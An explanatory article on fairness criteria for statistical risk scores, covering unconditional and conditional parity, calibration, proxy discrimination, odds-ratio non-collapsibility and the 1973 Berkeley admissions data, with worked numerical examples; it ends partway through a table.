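# Equal predictions across groups when a risk score also uses other predictors: unconditional and conditional fairness

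## Two meanings of equal predictions

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have an outcome such as a heart attack, a loan default or a new arrest. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and courts get these scores from statistical models fitted to past records. The people in those records differ by race, sex and other characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects. Researchers in statistics, computer science, law and actuarial science have written extensively about when a score treats these groups equally.

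Equal predictions can mean that groups receive the same scores overall. They can also mean that people from different groups receive the same score if they are alike in the relevant respects. A score can meet one requirement and fail the other, and it usually does when the groups differ in health, income or anything else that predicts the outcome.

Five quantities are enough to state the difference exactly:

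- Group (A) is the protected characteristic under comparison, such as recorded race or sex.
- The outcome (Y) is what the score is meant to predict, as it appears in the data.
- The other predictors (X) are everything the model may use apart from group, such as age or blood pressure.
- The score (R) is the model's prediction for a person, usually a probability.
- The permitted variables (L) are those among the other predictors that someone, perhaps a legislator or a regulator, has decided may justify a difference between groups.

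Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) call the features in this last set "permitted" in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, while Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) call them "legitimate" in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*.

### The definitions

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". R ⊥ A means that knowing someone's group doesn't help to guess their score, and R ⊥ A | L means the same among people with the same value of L.

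- Unconditional parity: the score has the same distribution in every group. R ⊥ A
- Conditional parity: among people with the same permitted variables, the score has the same distribution in every group. R ⊥ A | L
- No added information: once one knows the other predictors, group does not help to predict the outcome. Y ⊥ A | X
- Sufficiency: among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. Y ⊥ A | R
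- Separation: among people with the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in every group. R ⊥ A | Y
- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people with a score of p, a share p have the outcome. P(Y = 1 | R = p, A = a) = p

Calibration is slightly stronger than sufficiency. A score from 1 to 10 is sufficient if each value, such as 7, corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. It becomes calibrated only when each value is replaced with that frequency.

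Most of these requirements have several names. Unconditional parity is also called demographic parity, statistical parity or independence. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls separation "equalized odds", which for yes-or-no decisions means equal error rates. The same paper calls any criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the outcome, the group and the score. An auditor can check unconditional parity, separation, sufficiency and calibration from those three columns. To check conditional parity or "no added information", the auditor also needs the predictors.

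"Group-blind" is a good example of what Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Some people use it for a model that does not take group as an input, as *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) does. Others use it for scores that are the same for every group. Omitting group does not make the scores equal, because the remaining features correlate with group, as *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) notes. In a simulation in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), a credit model that omitted education still classified the more educated group as creditworthy more often, even among people with the same true label. Calling the model "group-omitting" and naming the kind of parity the scores satisfy is safer.

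### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, where A is the name of a group, not the variable. In group A, 600 people have hypertension, or high blood pressure, and in group B, 200 do. In both groups, the risk of some later illness is 30% with hypertension and 10% without it. Hypertension is the only other predictor, and the model gets the risks exactly right, so everyone with hypertension scores 30% and everyone else scores 10%.

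The average score in group A is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. In group B it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. Unconditional parity fails. Yet group adds no information: a doctor who already knows that a patient has hypertension learns nothing more about the risk from hearing the patient's group. (The odds ratio between the groups, a standard measure of such gaps, is about 1.7 before one takes hypertension into account and exactly 1 afterwards.)

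Suppose the two groups must now have equal average scores. The average over all 2,000 people is 18%, so the simplest fix is to subtract 4 points from every score in group A and add 4 points to every score in group B. Both groups then average 18%. But a person with hypertension now scores 26% in group A and 34% in group B, and a person without it scores 6% in group A and 14% in group B, so two people with the same record differ by 8 points if they are in different groups.

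| Requirement | Original scores | Scores after the 4-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional parity | Fails: averages of 22% and 14% | Averages match at 18%, distributions do not |
| Conditional parity, hypertension permitted | Holds | Fails by 8 points |
| No added information | Holds | Holds, since the people have not changed |
| Sufficiency | Holds | Holds, but only trivially |
| Calibration within groups | Holds | Fails by 4 points in each group |
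| Separation | Fails | Fails |

After the shift, sufficiency holds only trivially, because no score occurs in both groups and there is nothing to compare. Separation fails even for the original scores, which are correct for everyone. Of the 220 people in group A who fall ill, 180 (82%) had the higher score. In group B, 60 of the 140 who fall ill (43%) had it, because a larger share of the illness there occurs in people without hypertension. When the outcome is more frequent in one group, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both separation and calibration.

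Unconditional parity also requires more than equal averages. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, distinguishes a "strong" version, which requires equal distributions, from a "weak" one, which requires only equal averages. Boonen and colleagues and Sargeant and Magnusson all write their definitions in terms of averages. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe equality of the whole distribution as the strict form of conditional parity but test averages, which are easier to work with. The gap between the two versions can be large. Suppose a clinic treats everyone who scores 30% or more. Under the original scores, it treats 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. After the shift, it treats nobody in group A and still treats 200 people in group B.

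Matching the full distributions takes more than shifting the scores. One solution gives 400 people in each group a score of 10%, 400 a score of 20% and 200 a score of 30%, which again averages 18%. In group A, the scores of 20% have to go to 400 of the 600 people with hypertension, and in group B to 400 of the 800 without it. The records don't distinguish these people from the others with the same hypertension status, so they would have to be chosen at random. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) defines the general task as finding the score with the least prediction error among all those with the same distribution in both groups. That score may use group as an input, and in the hypertension example it has to. Without group, the only score that satisfies unconditional parity is the same number for everyone, because any score that depends on hypertension gives the same value to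 60% of group A but only 20% of group B.

American employment law calls the two sides of this conflict disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact means that one group ends up with worse results, whether or not anyone looked at group. Patty and Penn (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that reducing either can make the other worse, and that eliminating both is generally impossible. They illustrate this with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black firefighter would have won promotion on them. The firefighters who lost their promotions sued for disparate treatment, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

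Unconditional parity can still be reasonable. The example takes the 600 and the 200 as given, but someone who thinks the difference in hypertension comes from unequal treatment may not accept it as a reason for unequal scores. People also may not want individual differences to count in allocating some goods. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, mention places at public secondary schools, which authorities often allocate by lottery. Boonen and colleagues point to private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone on the same plan pays the same premium whatever their health. They warn that such rules make people at lower risk subsidise people at higher risk, though in health insurance that is arguably the purpose.

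### What conditional parity permits

Conditional parity is a family of requirements, one for each choice of permitted variables. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a woman at a consulting firm who complains of sex discrimination. By comparing herself with the men in her own position, she treats position as the permitted variable and implicitly accepts that the firm may treat other positions differently.

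If no variables are permitted, L is empty and everyone falls into a single class, so R ⊥ A | L becomes R ⊥ A, which is unconditional parity.

At the other extreme, L contains every predictor in X. A group-omitting model computes its score from X alone, so everyone with the same X gets the same score, whatever their group. Conditional parity then holds automatically, however good or bad the model is. Boonen and colleagues state both extremes explicitly. Ritov and colleagues call the requirement "vacuous" when the permitted variables include proxies, which are predictors correlated with group, such as zip code in a segregated city.

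Between the extremes, whether conditional parity holds depends on the choice of L. Suppose that the model in the example still omitted group but also used postcode, adding 10 points for people in one district. Half of the people with hypertension in group A live there, compared with a tenth of those in group B. This model satisfies conditional parity if both hypertension and postcode are permitted, but not if only hypertension is, because among people with hypertension, postcode adds an average of 5 points in group A and 1 point in group B.

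*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives an example from lending. If credit-score band is the permitted variable, men and women in the same band must have equal approval rates, but their overall approval rates may still differ if a larger share of one sex falls in the lower bands. The definition doesn't determine whether credit band should be permitted. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) argues that, for conditional parity in general, the choice of variables must be justified by law or domain knowledge rather than mathematics, and that the chosen variables can themselves encode past unfairness.

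Ritov and colleagues show that neither conditional nor unconditional parity implies the other. They use graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 to illustrate how holding a variable fixed can change the conclusion, and they add that unequal rates within departments could also cancel out in the overall rates.

### A property of the score and a property of the world

R ⊥ A | X describes the score, and a modeller can make it true by deleting the group column. The similar-looking Y ⊥ A | X describes the people in the data. It holds if people with the same X have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group, so adjusting the score can't make it true or false. The 4-point shift, for example, broke R ⊥ A | X but didn't affect Y ⊥ A | X.

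Whether group is informative depends on what X contains. If hypertension were removed from the records in the example, group would become informative, because the best available guess would be 22% for someone in group A and 14% for someone in group B. A claim that race or sex "adds nothing" to a prediction therefore always depends on which other predictors are used and how well the data record them.

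Suppose that the outcome is yes-or-no, that group adds no information about it once X is known, and that R is the true risk given X. Then R is calibrated within groups, and so it also satisfies sufficiency. For example, everyone in group A with a score of 30% has a 30% risk given their own X, and learning their group does not change that risk, so 30% of them will have the outcome. The same holds in group B and for every other score.

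This reasoning can break down when the outcome can take many values. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed an insurance portfolio with two ordinary predictors, X₁ and X₂. A customer's expected claim is X₁, and the variance of the claim is 1 + X₂². The protected characteristic adds no information about the claim once both predictors are known, but it correlates with X₁ at 0.1 and with X₂ at 0.9. The natural price is the expected claim. This price fails unconditional parity, separation and sufficiency. It fails sufficiency because it leaves out X₂. Among customers who pay the same price, group still helps to predict how widely their claims will vary, though not their average claim.

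Lindholm and colleagues took the result as a reason to doubt that these criteria suit insurance. They acknowledge that part of the problem comes from requiring whole distributions to be equal when the price describes only a mean, but their objection to unconditional parity does not depend on this. Under that criterion, an insurer whose customers show the 0.1 correlation could not charge X₁, while a competitor whose customers happen to show no correlation could, although X₁ predicts claims equally well at both companies.

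### What a group-omitting model estimates

When group does add information, a group-omitting model has to settle on one number for people whose risks differ. With enough data, a well-fitted model will settle on this one:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, a) · P(a | X)

The sum runs over the groups. P(Y | X, a) is the risk for people in group a with predictors X, and P(a | X) is the share of group a among everyone with those predictors. The model's estimate is an average of the group risks, weighted by these shares. If group adds no information once X is known, the group risks are equal and the estimate is correct for every group. Otherwise, with two groups, the estimate is too high for one group and too low for the other.

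If the risk with hypertension is instead 34% in group A and 18% in group B, the model still gives everyone with hypertension a score of 30%. Three quarters of the 800 people with hypertension belong to group A, so the estimate is 0.75 × 34% + 0.25 × 18% = 30%. This score is 4 points too low for group A and 12 points too high for group B. The error is larger for group B because it has fewer people with hypertension. Conditional parity given hypertension still holds exactly, but the score is no longer calibrated within groups.

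The weights also make a patient's score depend on who the other patients are. If the same model were trained at a hospital where group B makes up three quarters of the patients with hypertension, its estimate would be 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 18% = 22%, which is 8 points lower. The model doesn't take group as an input, but it uses hypertension partly as a clue to group, which Lindholm and colleagues call proxy discrimination. If the other predictors reveal group completely, every weight is 0 or 1 and the sum reduces to P(Y | X, a). In this limiting case, leaving group out changes nothing, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out.

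Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, study a remedy proposed by Lindholm and colleagues. It replaces P(a | X) with fixed weights, typically each group's share of the whole population. If the two groups are the same size, everyone with hypertension would score 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 18% = 26%, however many of them belonged to each group. The score no longer infers group from the other predictors, but 26% is still wrong for both groups, and their average scores still differ. When group adds no information, the new price equals the ordinary one that omits group. Computing the new price requires each group's separate risks, so someone must hold the group data that the insurer may be unable to collect. Zhang and colleagues use a trusted third party, which holds the group labels with random noise added.

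## How a group's odds ratio changes when clinical variables are added

Medical papers usually express the difference between two groups as an odds ratio. They often report it twice, once for group alone and once from a model that also includes age, blood pressure or other clinical variables. The two odds ratios can differ for several reasons, one of which is how odds ratios are calculated. The change therefore doesn't necessarily measure how much of the group difference the clinical variables explain, although readers tend to interpret it that way.

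### Odds and coefficients

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and a risk of 50% to odds of 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so it is 1 when the groups have the same risk.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds:

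log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · group + b₂ · hypertension

Here group is 1 for A and 0 for B, and hypertension is 1 for people who have it and 0 otherwise. Among people with the same hypertension status, being in A rather than B adds b₁ to the log odds. This multiplies the odds by e^b₁, the adjusted odds ratio for group. In a model refitted without hypertension, e^b₁ is the unadjusted odds ratio.

The same odds ratio can mean very different changes in risk. In *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, Van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023) imagine a drug that halves the odds of cardiovascular death. It would reduce a man's risk of 40% by 15 percentage points, but a woman's risk of under 1% by less than half a point.

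### Differences that vanish or appear

These are the counts for the hypertension example of the previous section:

| | Group A: ill | Group B: ill | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 180 of 600 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |
| No hypertension | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 1.73 |

The odds are 220/780 = 0.282 in group A and 140/860 = 0.163 in group B, so the unadjusted odds ratio is 1.73. Among people with the same hypertension status, the odds ratio is 1.00, so adding hypertension to the model reduces b₁ from 0.55 to 0. When the odds ratio is 1 at every value of the other predictors, group adds no information beyond those predictors.

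Adjustment can also produce a difference where there seemed to be none. Suppose that hypertension is as common as before, but that people in group A have a lower risk than people in group B with the same hypertension status:

| | Group A: ill | Group B: ill | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 144 of 600 (24%) | 68 of 200 (34%) | 0.61 |
| No hypertension | 36 of 400 (9%) | 112 of 800 (14%) | 0.61 |
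| Everyone | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 1.00 |

Group A has more hypertension, which raises its risk, but something else lowers its risk by just as much, so the two groups fall ill equally often. The bottom row therefore shows no association between group and illness, although group does help predict illness once hypertension status is known. A score based on hypertension alone would be too high for everyone in group A and too low for everyone in group B.

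Social scientists call this suppression. *Socioeconomic Status and Psychosocial Resources Mediate Racial/Ethnic Differences in Psychological Health* reports an example among gay and bisexual men. The direct association between being Latinx and experiencing everyday discrimination was negative (−0.131), though too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the indirect association through socioeconomic status was positive (0.162).

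### A change without any correlation

In both examples hypertension is more common in group A. One might expect that adding a predictor with the same distribution in both groups would leave the odds ratio alone. It doesn't. Suppose that half of each group has an advanced stage of some disease and half has an early stage, and that the outcome is a serious complication:

| | Group A: complication | Group B: complication | Odds ratio, A to B | Risk difference |
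|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced stage | 375 of 500 (75%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 3.00 | 25 points |
| Early stage | 125 of 500 (25%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 3.00 | 15 points |
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 2.33 | 20 points |

The odds ratio is exactly 3.00 at each stage but 2.33 overall, so no weighted average of the stages can give the overall figure. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. By contrast, the overall risk difference of 20 points is the average of the stage differences, 25 and 15. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) give weights that make the risk difference and the risk ratio average to their overall values, and prove that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

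The reason is that odds do not rise in a straight line with risk. If someone in group B has risk x, an odds ratio of 3 gives a similar person in group A a risk of 3x / (1 + 2x). This formula turns 10% into 25% and 50% into 75%. It would turn group B's average risk of 30% into 56.25%, but the average of 25% and 75% is only 50%. The formula's curve flattens as x grows, because no risk can exceed 100%, so the average of two points on the curve lies below it. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) uses curves of this kind to explain non-collapsibility in general. In the paper's extreme example, the other predictor varies so much that risks run from almost 0 to almost 100%, and an odds ratio of 10 at every value of the predictor becomes 1.6 overall.

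The odds ratio of 3.00 compares people at the same stage, and 2.33 compares the groups as a whole, so both are correct. The gap between them does not come from poor study design, since randomisation and a large sample would not prevent it. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug has an odds ratio of 8.0 among patients with a certain biomarker, 8.0 among patients without it, and 4.8 among all patients together.

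*Rothman diagrams* (2023) finds that when the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup, non-collapsibility alone pulls the overall ratio towards 1 but never past it. It therefore can't turn a higher risk into a lower one, or create a difference where there is none, as in the suppression example. A later paper with the same name (2025) adds that the change is small unless the added variable is a strong risk factor and the odds ratio is far from 1.

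Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, thinks the problem is usually trivial in epidemiology. In his example, exposure doubles the risk in both men and women, 22.5% of participants fall ill, and the odds ratio is 2.43 before adjustment for sex and 2.50 after it. For a rare outcome, the difference nearly disappears because the odds are almost the same as the risk. A large shift in the odds ratio for a rare disease therefore needs another explanation. For common outcomes and strong predictors, however, the arithmetic alone can change the odds ratio considerably.

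### Deleting group

So far group has stayed in the model while another predictor came in. Taking group out changes the coefficients of the predictors that remain. Suppose that hypertension and group both matter, and that the groups are the same size:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with hypertension | 210 of 600 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 250 of 800 (31.25%) |
| Ill, without hypertension | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) |
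| Odds ratio for hypertension | 2.15 | 2.25 | 2.95 |
| True average risk | 29% | 12% | 20.5% |
| Average prediction without group | 24.1% | 16.9% | 20.5% |

Within each group, the odds of illness are about 2.2 times as high with hypertension as without it. A model that omits group uses only the last column, which gives an odds ratio of 2.95. This ratio is higher than in either group because hypertension is associated with group, so the ratio also reflects part of the difference between groups. The model predicts the right total number of illnesses, but it underestimates risk in group A by 4.9 percentage points and overestimates it in group B by the same amount.

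Hypertension itself accounts for only part of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups' average predictions. Weighting the groups equally, as in the insurance remedy described earlier, would give people with hypertension a predicted risk of 27.5% and everyone else 15%. The group averages would then be 22.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 5 points. The other 2.2 points of the original gap come from using hypertension as a proxy for group.

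The individual errors are less even than the averages. A person in group B with hypertension and a person in group A without it both have a true risk of 20%, but the model gives the first a score of 31.25% and the second a score of 13.3%.

### What the added variable may be

A fall in a group's odds ratio after adjustment can mean different things, depending on how the added variable relates to group membership and to the outcome.

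The added variable may be a confounder, meaning a common cause of group and outcome. The unadjusted ratio then mixes the effect of group with the effect of the confounder, and adjustment removes this distortion. The variable may instead be a mediator, meaning that group affects it and it in turn affects the outcome. The unadjusted ratio is then undistorted, and adjustment leaves only the part of the group difference that does not pass through the mediator.

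Socioeconomic position can be both a confounder and a mediator of the association between race and health. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, note that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the association because of earlier social and historical processes. Socioeconomic position in adulthood, which is what most studies measure, looks more like a mediator, since a person's race is fixed long before their income. If Black patients have worse health partly because discrimination has lowered their incomes, adjusting for income removes that part of the difference, and a conclusion that race "has little effect" then applies only to what remains.

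A variable can also stand in for an unrecorded cause. If polluted air causes an illness, adding postcode to the model may lower the group's odds ratio much as adding air quality would, even though moving to another postcode with the same air would not change anyone's risk. But a variable that correlates with group and is unrelated to the outcome within each group leaves the group's odds ratio unchanged. It matters only if someone removes group from the model, because it then acts as a proxy for group.

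Noisy measurement of a clinical variable can also distort the group's odds ratio. In the first example, group adds nothing once hypertension is known. Suppose, though, that the medical records miss half of all hypertension in both groups. The people with no recorded hypertension then include 300 unrecorded cases in group A and 100 in group B. Of the 700 people with no recorded hypertension in group A, 130 fall ill (18.6%), compared with 110 of the 900 in group B (12.2%). The odds ratio among them is 1.64, although it would be 1.00 with accurate records. A reader could easily mistake this for a separate effect of group, perhaps a genetic one.

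Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe a real example of this problem in studies, which often use income to measure economic circumstances. At the same income, racial minorities in the United States have only a fraction of the wealth of white people. Some surveys also group everyone above a certain income together, with the cutoff at $50,000 in one large health survey and $25,000 in another. A racial difference that remains after adjusting for income may therefore still be economic.

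Adjustment can even introduce a distortion if the added variable is a collider, meaning a common effect of two other variables. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) gives the example of smoking in pregnancy. Several studies that adjusted for the week of delivery found that women who smoked more had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a serious complication. Placental disease can cause both early delivery and pre-eclampsia, and comparing only women who delivered in the same week creates a misleading association between smoking and pre-eclampsia.

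The coefficients alone cannot distinguish these cases. Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, derive an exact formula for the relation between the two odds ratios. For two groups and a yes-or-no predictor such as hypertension, it amounts to this:

unadjusted odds ratio = odds ratio among people with hypertension × (k_B / k_A)

In each group, k is the share of ill people who have hypertension divided by the share of healthy people who have it. In the first example, k is 81.8% / 53.8% = 1.52 in group A and 42.9% / 16.3% = 2.63 in group B. The odds ratio among people with hypertension is 1, so the unadjusted ratio is 2.63 / 1.52 = 1.73, as before. The formula uses only counts from the table, and Stanghellini and Doretti point out that it is the same whether group affects the added variable or the added variable affects group.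 A confounder and a mediator can therefore produce identical numbers.

A variable's causal role matters when deciding whether it may justify unequal scores, though not when the only goal is to predict the outcome. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, advises researchers to choose adjustment variables based on causal assumptions rather than the data alone, but papers often leave those assumptions out. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues looked at 836 empirical studies in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* from 2013 to 2016. Of these, 515 adjusted for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only a third of those gave an explicit reason.

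### How much a variable explains

Even when the causal role is clear, the fall in the odds ratio is a poor measure of how much a variable explains. Consider the disease-stage example again, but with 62.5% of group A at the advanced stage instead of 50%. Group A's overall risk rises to 56.25%, and the unadjusted odds ratio becomes exactly 3.00, the same as the adjusted ratio. Stage raises the odds ninefold in both groups, and more of group A has advanced disease, yet comparing the two ratios would suggest that stage explains nothing. The ratios match because the difference in stage raises the unadjusted ratio by as much as non-collapsibility lowers it.

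Standardised risks avoid this problem. The FDA describes the calculation for a trial: fit a logistic model, predict every participant's risk first with the treatment and then without it, and average each set of predictions. To compare groups, one predicts everyone's risk as if they belonged to group A and then as if they belonged to group B. Both averages then refer to the same mix of patients. This is what the constructed populations look like with the mix of the two groups combined:

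| Population | Unadjusted odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | Actual risk gap, A minus B | Standardised risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vanishes | 1.73 | 1.00 | 8 points | 0 points |
| Difference appears | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0 points | −7 points |
| Same mix of stages | 2.33 | 3.00 | 20 points | 20 points |
| More advanced disease in A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 26.3 points | 20.6 points |
| Group later deleted | 3.00 | about 2.2 | 17 points | 12 points |

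When both groups have the same mix of stages, the risk gap correctly stays at 20 points after adjusting for stage. When group A has more advanced disease, the adjustment reduces the gap by 5.6 points, a contribution that the odds ratios don't show. In the last row, the odds ratio minus 1 falls from 2.0 to 1.2, so a paper might say that hypertension explains 40% of the excess odds, but the risk gap shrinks by only 29%.

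Standardised risks depend on the mix one chooses. In the last row, the gap would be 13 points with group A's share of hypertension and 11 points with group B's, so a paper needs to state which mix it used. Standardised risks also cannot show whether hypertension is a confounder or a mediator. For readers who prefer odds ratios, *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* proposes computing both figures within subgroups, once with each group's own mix and once with a common mix, which puts them on the same scale.

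Many epidemiologists still count a variable as a confounder if adding it changes the coefficient by 10% or more. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, tested this rule in simulations of 1,372 conditions. The rule could overstate or understate confounding, or indicate confounding where none existed. They recommend reweighting the people in the data until the groups have the same mix of the other variables, then comparing the reweighted odds ratio with the unadjusted one.

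Their real example, on cholesterol and hypertension in 349 Dutch adults, is less convincing. The odds ratio was 2.46 unadjusted, 2.53 after ordinary adjustment for physical activity and 2.69 after reweighting. They attribute the difference between the last two to non-collapsibility, but that should make the reweighted ratio smaller than the adjusted one, as it did in their simulations. Chance or an imperfect model is a more likely explanation.

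Daniel and colleagues criticize the "difference method" in mediation research for a related reason. The method measures a mediator's contribution by how much adding it to the model changes the group's coefficient. With odds ratios, that change reflects both mediation and non-collapsibility.

### When the wrong odds ratio changes the scores

Non-collapsibility can also make predictions wrong. When a hospital adopts a risk model from elsewhere, the scores are often too high or too low on average. Recalibration, a common remedy, multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same number. To find this number, people often divide the odds of the observed average risk by the odds of the average prediction.

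Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, show that correcting a model's predicted odds using average risks changes them too little. In their example, half the patients have a true risk of 10% and a predicted risk of 1/7, and the other half have a true risk of 50% and a predicted risk of 3/5. In both halves, the true odds are two thirds of the predicted odds, so the predicted odds should be multiplied by 2/3. The average true risk is 30% and the average predicted risk is 37.1%. These have odds of 0.429 and 0.590, which give a multiplier of 0.725.

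| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Original prediction | 14.3% | 60% | 37.1% |
| After multiplying the odds by 2/3 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| After multiplying the odds by 0.725 | 10.8% | 52.1% | 31.4% |

The shortfall grows with the spread of the predictions, so it is largest for models that separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found this shortfall in a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The model overestimated the risk for patients with no previous flare-ups. The right correction was 0.358, but the simple method gave 0.403.

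A hospital that has the individual predictions and outcomes can find the right number by fitting a logistic regression that keeps the predicted log odds fixed and estimates only the intercept. If it has only summary figures, it can use an approximation from Sadatsafavi and colleagues that also takes the variance of the predictions into account. For the lung-disease model, this approximation gave 0.362.

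A hospital could apply the same remedy to one group at a time, for example when a model that omits group overestimates risk in group B. In the population where the model predicted an average risk of 16.9% for group B instead of 12%, multiplying group B's predicted odds by about 0.66 brings the average to 12%. But people in group B with hypertension then score 23.1% instead of their true 20%, and those without it score 9.2% instead of 10%. These errors remain because the correction doesn't change the odds ratio for hypertension, which was inflated to 2.95 when group was removed from the model.

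## Berkeley admissions and the definition of conditional parity

The best-known example of a group difference that changes when one holds another variable fixed comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 3,738 of the 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of the 4,321 women (35%) whose applications were complete enough to decide on. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell investigated whether this difference was due to discrimination. All three worked at Berkeley, and Hammel was an associate dean of its graduate division.

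If sex and admission had been unrelated, about 1,771 women would have been admitted, 277 more than were. Chance alone would almost never produce such a shortfall. Faculty in each department made most of the admission decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 departments had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

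Women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. The correlation between the share of men among a department's applicants and its admission rate was 0.56, and 0.65 in the 17 largest departments.

### How the gap reverses

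Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications. These are two of them, with the numbers admitted worked out from the percentages:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
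| Both | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a much lower rate in the two combined. The overall rate for each sex is an average of its two departmental rates, weighted by the share of its applicants in each department. For men it is 0.69 × 62% + 0.31 × 6%, or about 45%. For women it is 0.24 × 82% + 0.76 × 7%, or about 25%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

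The reversal is only partial across all six departments. Overall, 45% of men and 30% of women were admitted, but women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in the other two. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which proposes a method for splitting a change in a total into contributions from its parts, attributes 12.7 points of this 14.2-point gap to departments A and B. Both departments were large and had high admission rates, and most of their applicants were men.

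Bickel and colleagues also invented a simpler case with two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics admits half its applicants of each sex, and social warfare admits a third. Most men apply to machismatics and most women to social warfare, so 45.5% of men and 38.5% of women get in overall, although both departments treat the sexes identically.

### What Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded

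To correct for where people applied, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied to it, then added the results to get an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The departments had admitted 1,493, or 60 more, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. In the four previous years, they had admitted between 4 fewer and 25 more women than expected, which chance could easily explain. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women and had shown a small bias in their favour in 1973.

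They used "bias" to mean only an association between sex and admission too strong to be chance, and "discrimination" to mean that sex had influenced a decision when it was irrelevant to the applicant's qualifications. To infer discrimination from bias, they had to assume that the men and women who applied to a department were equally well qualified. They considered checking this assumption against test scores and undergraduate grades but thought the practical difficulties were too great.

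The assumption also matters for the bias in favour of women. Their method gives about 15 more women admitted than expected across the six large departments. Department A admitted 19 more than expected, and the other five together admitted 4 fewer. The admission figures do not show whether Department A favoured women or the 108 women who applied there were unusually strong candidates.

Bickel and colleagues thought women were still disadvantaged in education, because upbringing and schooling steered them towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded, with worse job prospects. Mathematics was one of the main obstacles, and the departments that required more of it tended to be easier to enter. Bickel and colleagues also said their finding did not rule out prejudice in individual cases.

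There was a further reason for caution, which they illustrated by changing the decisions at their imaginary university:

| | Equal treatment | Opposite biases |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics, men | 200 of 400 | 250 of 400 |
| Machismatics, women | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Social warfare, men | 50 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Social warfare, women | 150 of 450 | 200 of 450 |
| All men | 250 of 550 | 250 of 550 |
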